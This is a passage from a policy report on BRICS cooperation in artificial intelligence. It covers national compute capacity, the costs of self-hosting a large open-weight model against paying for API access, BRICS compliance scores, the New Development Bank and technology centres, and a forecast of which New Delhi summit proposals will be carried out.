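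South Africa's figure comes from Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company. In 2025 it announced that it would install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in the country and 12,000 across Africa over several years. That would be enough to run many models and train modest ones.

The United Arab Emirates has by far the largest single project, but American companies supply the chips and will use much of the capacity. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that hosting a company's headquarters or data centre does not mean a government controls the activity there. Their Cambridge report profiles 47 countries and territories, but not Egypt, Ethiopia or Iran, the members with the least compute.

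Country rankings of computing power are especially doubtful. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, credits the Emirates with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch AI's figure of "more than 15 million" for the entire world. The ranking probably includes planned data centres that have not yet been built.

Cheap hydroelectric power may not make up for Ethiopia's lack of chips. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, Lokshin (2026) examined this question with a trade model covering 85 countries. The cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 per cent between them, because most of it goes on hardware that has a world price. Slightly more expensive loans or doubts about data protection can cancel the saving on electricity. The paper covers exports, which depend on the trust of foreign customers. A government that only wants to serve its own offices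 needs less trust from abroad, but it pays the same price for chips.

### What it costs to run a free model

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. This figure is probably rounded. Moonshot made the model by further training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), and further training doesn't normally change the number of parameters.

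The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 8 bits, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes. At 4 bits they take up 1.4 terabytes, usually with a small loss of accuracy. A common server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 1.13 terabytes. The ministry therefore needs three servers at 8 bits and two at 4 bits, which leaves some memory for the users' text. The server counts are the same for 3 trillion parameters.

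The costs below are based on round-number assumptions: each server costs $400,000 with its networking, is used for four years, and draws 14 kilowatts including cooling, and electricity costs 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | 4 bits per parameter | 8 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB |
| Servers | 2 | 3 |
| Purchase price | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Hardware, per year | $200,000 | $300,000 |
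| Electricity, per year | $25,000 | $37,000 |
| Total, per year | $225,000 | $337,000 |

A ministry without a suitable server room would pay more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of that site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent including buildings and power equipment, compared with the $50,000 per chip assumed here. The ministry would also need engineers, and hiring four at $50,000 a year each would bring the 4-bit total to $425,000.

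The ministry could instead send its questions over the internet to Moonshot, which would run the model for a fee. Willison gives the price as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of a word. A question with 2,000 tokens of background and a 1,000-token answer costs 1.4 cents. If 500 officials each ask ten questions on each of 250 working days, the ministry pays $17,500 a year, a small fraction of the cost of its own servers.

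With 10,000 officials the bill rises to $350,000, which is more than the cost of hardware and electricity but less than the total with engineers. The ministry breaks even at about 30 million questions a year. At that volume its two servers would have to produce roughly 4,000 tokens a second throughout an eight-hour day. They might be able to, but the ministry would have to test this and would probably want a spare server.

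Saving money is therefore a weak reason for most ministries to run the largest open-weight models themselves. Using an open-weight model over the internet doesn't save money either, since Moonshot charges the same as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. The better reason is control over data and supply. Because the weights are public, a ministry could also pay a local company to host the model, or share servers with other ministries, which would spread the cost over more users.

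Smaller models need much less hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model takes up about 53 gigabytes and fits on a single H200 chip, while Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model fits on a good gaming graphics card. In August 2025, researchers at Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer chips matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, a poor country willing to wait a year can do a lot with hardware that costs a few thousand dollars.

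### Which barriers remain

Members that use free model weights pay no licence fee and don't need the developer's permission. Chips are the most expensive remaining barrier, and for several members the supply depends on an American licence. A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand exceeds supply worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Members that wanted to buy Chinese chips instead would have to wait for Huawei to resume its launch abroad.

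Electricity is a smaller problem for a ministry than for a country that wants to train models. Two servers with cooling draw 28 kilowatts, which almost any capital city can supply. But the servers need uninterrupted power, so in a city with frequent power cuts the ministry also has to pay for batteries and a diesel generator.

Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. Someone has to divide the model between servers, keep it fast, install security fixes and notice when it gives bad answers. Engineers who can do this can earn far more in Dubai or London than in a ministry in Addis Ababa. Chinese chips would make the job harder because their software is weaker.

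Downloading Kimi's weights also won't improve its Amharic if it was trained on little Amharic text. The ministry would have to collect language data, as India has done, and train the model further, which takes more memory than running it. Models also tend to split Amharic into more tokens than English, so the same question costs more over the internet and takes longer on the ministry's own servers.

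## What BRICS has carried out before and since the summit

The leaders' call for better access to AI resources will help a ministry that lacks chips and engineers only if a government acts on it. BRICS leaders have made promises at every summit since 2009, and researchers have checked whether some of those promises were kept. The group has also set up a bank and several technology centres, whose results are easier to judge.

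### How researchers score compliance

The BRICS Research Group at the University of Toronto and a research centre at RANEPA, a Russian state academy for civil servants, jointly tracked compliance with summit commitments from the 2011 summit. Since the 2023 cycle they have published separately because of "legal uncertainties", probably a reference to sanctions. The latest study is the *2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report* by Ignatov, Popova and colleagues (2025) at RANEPA. Neither team appears to have assessed compliance with the commitments from the 2025 Rio summit, including those in its statement on AI.

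The researchers choose a few commitments from a declaration and collect public evidence of what each member did about them. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The formula 50 × (S + 1) turns an average score S into a percentage, so a member that scored 0 on every commitment would get 50 per cent. On a promise about voting shares in the International Monetary Fund, for example, five of the nine members assessed complied fully, two partly and two not at all, which gives an average of +0.33, or 67 per cent.

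The table compares the Kazan result with figures from Kirton and Larionova's *Accountability for Effectiveness in Global Governance* (2018), Daily Maverick's *SA letting the BRICS side down, report finds* (2019), and the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*.

| Summit | Commitments scored | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS, 2009–2014 | 29 of 270 | 73% |
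| BRICS, Johannesburg 2018 | 10 of 73 | 85% |
| BRICS, Kazan 2024 | 8 of 250 | 83% |
| G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 | 13 | 70% |

The figure for 2009–2014 is an average of six summit averages, and the perfect score for 2009 comes from a single commitment. Giving all 29 commitments equal weight lowers the 2009–2014 figure to about 69 per cent. BRICS members seem to keep their commitments better than G20 members do, but different teams chose and graded the commitments in 2024, which could explain the gap.

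BRICS members' compliance with their digital commitments averaged 76 per cent from 2011 to 2023 and 100 per cent in 2024, when all nine members complied fully. The 2024 score covers only one of 18 digital commitments, in which the leaders at Kazan noted the need for more dialogue within BRICS and encouraged policy exchanges on AI.

### Why the scores are too generous

Under RANEPA's guidelines, a member earns +1 on the AI commitment only if it takes part in dialogue within BRICS, tackles AI's risks and uses AI to help development. For India, Ignatov and colleagues list a planned training centre in the state of Haryana, talks with Indonesia that covered AI, and a BRICS meeting on industry in March 2025. For Russia, they list school courses, research grants and the same meeting. None of these clearly addresses misuse, misinformation, privacy or bias. If both countries had scored 0 instead of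 +1, the average for AI would have been 89 per cent.

The March meeting also counts towards the scores of Brazil and China. Domestic measures count too, on the grounds that most members are developing countries, so any progress at home helps development. Brazil gets credit for its Senate's AI bill, although it dates from 2023, before the Kazan summit. China gets credit for a Communist Party study session on AI. The bill and the study session would very probably have happened without BRICS.

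Compliance scores also depend on which commitments are assessed. RANEPA assessed 8 of 250, and it prefers measurable commitments that members can fulfil within a year. *Compliance with BRICS Priority Commitments* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) gives average scores for 2011–2015 of +0.57 for priority commitments and +0.40 for the others. Researchers also disagree on the number of commitments. Kirton and Larionova count 91 in the 2014 declaration, while RANEPA counts 68.

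A Russian state academy also ranked Russia joint first with China. This doesn't prove bias, but an outside team should repeat the scoring before anyone relies on the ranking.

The scores still show that members rarely ignore or contradict the promises RANEPA selects, since it gave a −1 in only 5 of 72 cases. But a high score is weak evidence that the promise caused the action. Members would probably also score close to 100 per cent on the AI wording of the New Delhi Declaration, because almost all of them will hold a meeting on AI and announce a national programme in the next year anyway.

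### The New Development Bank

The New Development Bank is the best example of BRICS turning a promise into a working institution. It began operating in Shanghai in 2016, two years after its founding treaty, according to BRICS Brasil's *BRICS Bank*. By the end of March 2026, the bank had approved $42.9 billion for 140 projects. Borrowers will have received less than this so far, because approved loans can take years to pay out.

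The New Development Bank approved a record 19 projects in 2025, worth $3.2 billion, according to Brasil 247's *BRICS Consolidates the NDB as the Global South’s Bank* (2026). In June 2026 its directors approved a loan of up to $1 billion for water, sanitation, electricity and waste services in eight South African cities, according to the bank's *NDB Board of Directors convened its 51st meeting in Shanghai* (2026).

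The New Development Bank has its own capital and staff, so it doesn't need a new mandate every time the BRICS chair changes. It also borrows from investors, and Molina's *New Development Bank consolidates strategic expansion and reinforces commitment to sustainable development* reports that it raised $16.1 billion in 2024. According to the bank's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), other development banks co-financed eight of its projects in 2025, which suggests that they consider it a competent partner.

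Disputes between members have not stopped the bank from lending. It kept lending to India after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in 2020. It froze new business in Russia after countries outside BRICS imposed sanctions that could have cut the bank off from dollar investors.

So far the New Development Bank has mainly financed infrastructure, but could finance some of what AI needs. In May 2026 its president, Dilma Rousseff, said it would support digital infrastructure and "intelligent hospitals" as it drew up a strategy for the next five years, according to TV BRICS's *President of New Development Bank Dilma Rousseff* (2026). More than a third of its 2025 approvals were "non-sovereign", meaning the borrower was not a national government, so a data-centre company might qualify as well as a ministry. But the borrower would have to repay the loan and would still need to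 find a chip supplier.

### Technology centres

The BRICS technology bodies have mostly trained people, held forums and introduced companies to one another. The busiest are in China.

The BRICS Partnership on New Industrial Revolution, a programme for cooperating on industrial technology, dates from 2018 and has an innovation centre in Xiamen, China. The centre runs courses and offers a scholarship called the "Golden Egret". Participants signed 14 industry projects at the partnership's September 2025 forum, according to Yicai Global's *BRICS Forum in Xiamen Seals 14 Industry Deals*. Because signing is an early stage, some of these projects may never be built.

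The Xiamen centre also serves China's industrial diplomacy beyond BRICS. *China expands industrial cooperation platforms with focus on BRICS* (Bi, 2026) reports that the centre met consular officials from the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand to discuss training and industrial projects. Of these countries, only Thailand has a formal connection to BRICS, as a partner country.

The UN's industrial development agency coordinates the BRICS Centre for Industrial Competencies (2026), which the leaders praised in New Delhi. In its first year, to April 2026, it registered more than 200 manufacturers and held three matchmaking sessions. More than 60 companies took part in direct exchanges, which produced over 140 "business and technology opportunities". This is a reasonable start for a small networking service, but the opportunities may not lead to contracts, and at that point the centre had partner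 institutions in only China, India and Russia.

In September 2025, Xiamen also launched the first node of a BRICS digital industry network, which 71 organisations had applied to join. China did this before it had the members' collective approval. A year later, the leaders in New Delhi "took note" of China's suggestion for a digital ecosystem network, which appears to be the same project or its successor.

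The China-BRICS AI centre in Shanghai was launched in July 2024, three months before Xi presented it to the Kazan summit, and opened in January 2025 with a platform for matching companies, transferring technology and training staff, according to Jiang. SHINE's *Shanghai unveils major AI initiatives, strengthens ties with BRICS* reports that the opening was part of an event about Shanghai's own AI plans.

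In July 2025 the centre set up a committee of companies and published a framework meant to guide "the global expansion of AI enterprises", according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). A year later, students visiting the centre tried a video generator from MiniMax, a palm-payment system from Tencent, smart glasses and a robotic exoskeleton, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. All were from Chinese companies. The centre trains foreign officials and promotes Chinese exports, but there is no sign that it has given other members a shared model or computing power.

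The AI research group at the BRICS Institute of Future Networks has less to show. In 2023 Xi told the Johannesburg summit that the members had agreed to launch it soon. Its job is joint research on algorithms, standards and uses of AI, but its published results are hard to find. China is still opening new bodies, most recently a research centre in Beijing on "new quality productive forces". Xinhua's *China-BRICS New Quality Productive Forces Research Center opens in Beijing* (2026) describes the centre as a place for joint studies and training.

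### Promises that stalled

BRICS leaders backed a vaccine research centre in 2018. It opened in 2022 but was still at "a networking stage" three years later, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Internal Dilemmas of BRICS* (2025). It connects national laboratories, each of which depends on its own government for money. In New Delhi, President Cyril Ramaphosa praised the centre, but it is not an encouraging precedent for the AI testing body he proposed.

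The proposed BRICS credit rating agency is a closer precedent for the startup fund. India promoted the idea when it chaired the group in 2016, and the leaders welcomed experts "exploring the possibility" of creating one. By 2025 the agency still did not exist. Investors would have had little reason to trust ratings from an agency owned by the governments it rated, and members disagreed about whether they needed it.

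In 2012, South African promoters announced an undersea cable that would link the five original members. It would have run about 34,000 kilometres, from Russia's Pacific coast to Brazil. The project attracted political interest but not enough money, and nobody built it. At the New Delhi summit in 2026, the leaders offered talks about undersea cables.

### What has happened on AI since the summit

As of early December 2026, the main BRICS follow-up on AI was a joint statement by representatives of the members' parliaments, who met in New Delhi on 27 October. IANS lists ten participating countries, which is every member except Saudi Arabia.

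The parliaments repeated much of the leaders' wording, including AI's "immense opportunity" for growth. They restored "equitable" to the phrase about access to AI resources and wanted to strengthen members' "digital sovereignty" by protecting personal data and building national technology industries. But they said access should be "in accordance with national priorities and applicable laws", which lets each country decide how much to share. Parliaments could do more than the diplomats because they can pass laws and approve spending, but they did not promise to do either in the reported statement.

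There is no sign yet of a launch, host or list of members for Xi's open-source community. In mid-November a Brazilian article still described it as a proposal that the declaration had not formally established, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *China Wants to Expand Open AI in BRICS*. The article quotes Luca Belli, a technology law specialist in Rio de Janeiro, who wants Brazil to help shape the community. Brazil has resources to contribute, since its national AI plan for 2024–2028 envisages about 23 billion reais of investment, partly for models in Portuguese.

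Three months is too short to call the community a failure. The Shanghai AI centre opened nearly six months after its launch, and China has a good reason to save an announcement for its own year as chair.

AI cooperation has moved faster outside BRICS. China and Russia have formally accepted the WAICO treaty since the summit, and South Africa has announced its AI talent centre with China. Neither project needed the agreement of the other BRICS members.

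### China's year as chair

By early December China had not published a detailed programme on AI for 2027, so most accounts of its plans are informed guesses. Farhana Paruk, a South African specialist, thinks BRICS has already moved from dialogue to practical cooperation, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *China’s 2027 BRICS presidency expected to prioritize local-currency payments, AI, clean energy*. The same source lists AI governance, digital standards, shared testing environments, startup funding and skills among the possible subjects for China's presidency.

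Chinese academics have suggested more detailed plans. Jiang (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends a committee for regular talks on AI strategy, common guidelines for assessing and certifying AI security, and "computing nodes" in the Middle East, South-East Asia, Africa and South America. He also proposes joint funds to support AI companies from research to sale, and an online service to match users with available computing power. Jiang, a Shanghai academic, wrote before the summit and does not speak for the government, but his proposals are a reasonable indication of what Chinese officials might consider.

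He acknowledges that members mean different things by "digital sovereignty", which creates obstacles. Brazil lets personal data go abroad under suitable agreements, while Russia requires it to be stored at home and wants its own chips and models. India focuses on having its own computing power. A Russian hospital that is not allowed to send its records abroad would therefore have little use for a computing node in São Paulo.

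The members also differ in their relations with Western suppliers. In his longer report for Fudan University, Jiang puts India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that depend heavily on Western technology, while sanctions have forced Russia and Iran to rely more on themselves. The operator of a shared node could not safely serve Iran using American chips, and could use Huawei chips only if China had enough to spare.

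### Which New Delhi proposals are likely to happen

The past cases suggest looking for money, permanent staff, a country willing to lead, and the absence of a serious dispute. The New Development Bank had the first three from the start and has survived disputes. China's technology centres have depended mainly on one government that wanted them and could act alone. The cable and the rating agency had supporters but lacked adequate common funding.

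This is a rough test drawn from a few cases, and work by Kirton and Larionova is a reason for caution. They compare BRICS commitments with and without "catalysts", which are details such as a deadline or a named organisation that are supposed to improve compliance. Commitments with catalysts averaged +0.40 and those without averaged +0.48. This suggests that a deadline in a declaration can't replace a budget, though the comparison covers only 32 commitments and uses the same lenient scores.

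The last column of the table gives a forecast based on this record.

| Proposal | Money and staff | Lead country | Main difficulty | Likely position at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing the Rio statement | None assigned | None | No one has a specific task | Reaffirmed in another text |
| Open-source AI community | China could use its Shanghai centre | China | Indian distrust; limits on strong models | Launched, mostly with Chinese models |
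| AI courses and seminars | Chinese centres already run them | China | Few trainees per country | Held |
| Digital cloud platform | China could build it | China | Scarce chips; data laws | Partly working, with little shared compute |
| AI for industry and smart factories | Existing centres; projects need investors | China | Whose standards to use | Some pilot projects |
| Engineers' alliance and recognised skills | Little needed for the alliance | China | National licensing rules | Alliance formed; recognition unfinished |
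| Digital agriculture network | Unclear | India | Different data and languages | Exchanges between institutes |
| Incubator Network | National contact offices | India | Keeping members active | Meetings and introductions |
| Startup Innovation Fund | None | India | Who pays and who decides | Still under discussion |
| Roadmap for global governance reform | Officials can write it | China, on India's idea | Disputes over UN reform | Adopted as a text |
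| Independent AI testing | None | South Africa | Access to models | Expert talks at most |

The courses are the most likely to happen, since China already has the teachers and premises. The open-source community is also likely to appear in some form. Chinese companies already publish their models, so a basic version needs little more than a website and a few staff, and Xi would find it embarrassing to host the next summit without one. It will do more than showcase Chinese models if other members help run it and it hosts their work, such as an Indian speech model or Brazilian training data.

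The cloud platform is harder to predict because it is so loosely defined. China can easily provide a portal with courses and business contacts. Giving Ethiopia free or cheap computing time would cost much more, and Chinese companies are competing for the chips this would require.

India's proposals will lose some political backing when another country takes over the chair. The Incubator Network can still continue if national offices respond to messages and a few incubators find it useful. The startup fund needs money, and India could keep it going by making the first contribution. When India hosts the New Development Bank's annual meeting in 2027, it can also ask whether the bank could manage the fund.

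Of the proposals in the table, independent testing is the least likely to succeed. South Africa is the only government publicly pressing for it, and it does not control the models or the funding. The most realistic first step would be a joint test of a few open-weight models in several African and Asian languages, with each country paying its own researchers. If China's programme for 2027 includes shared testing environments, South Africa could propose this test as their first use.
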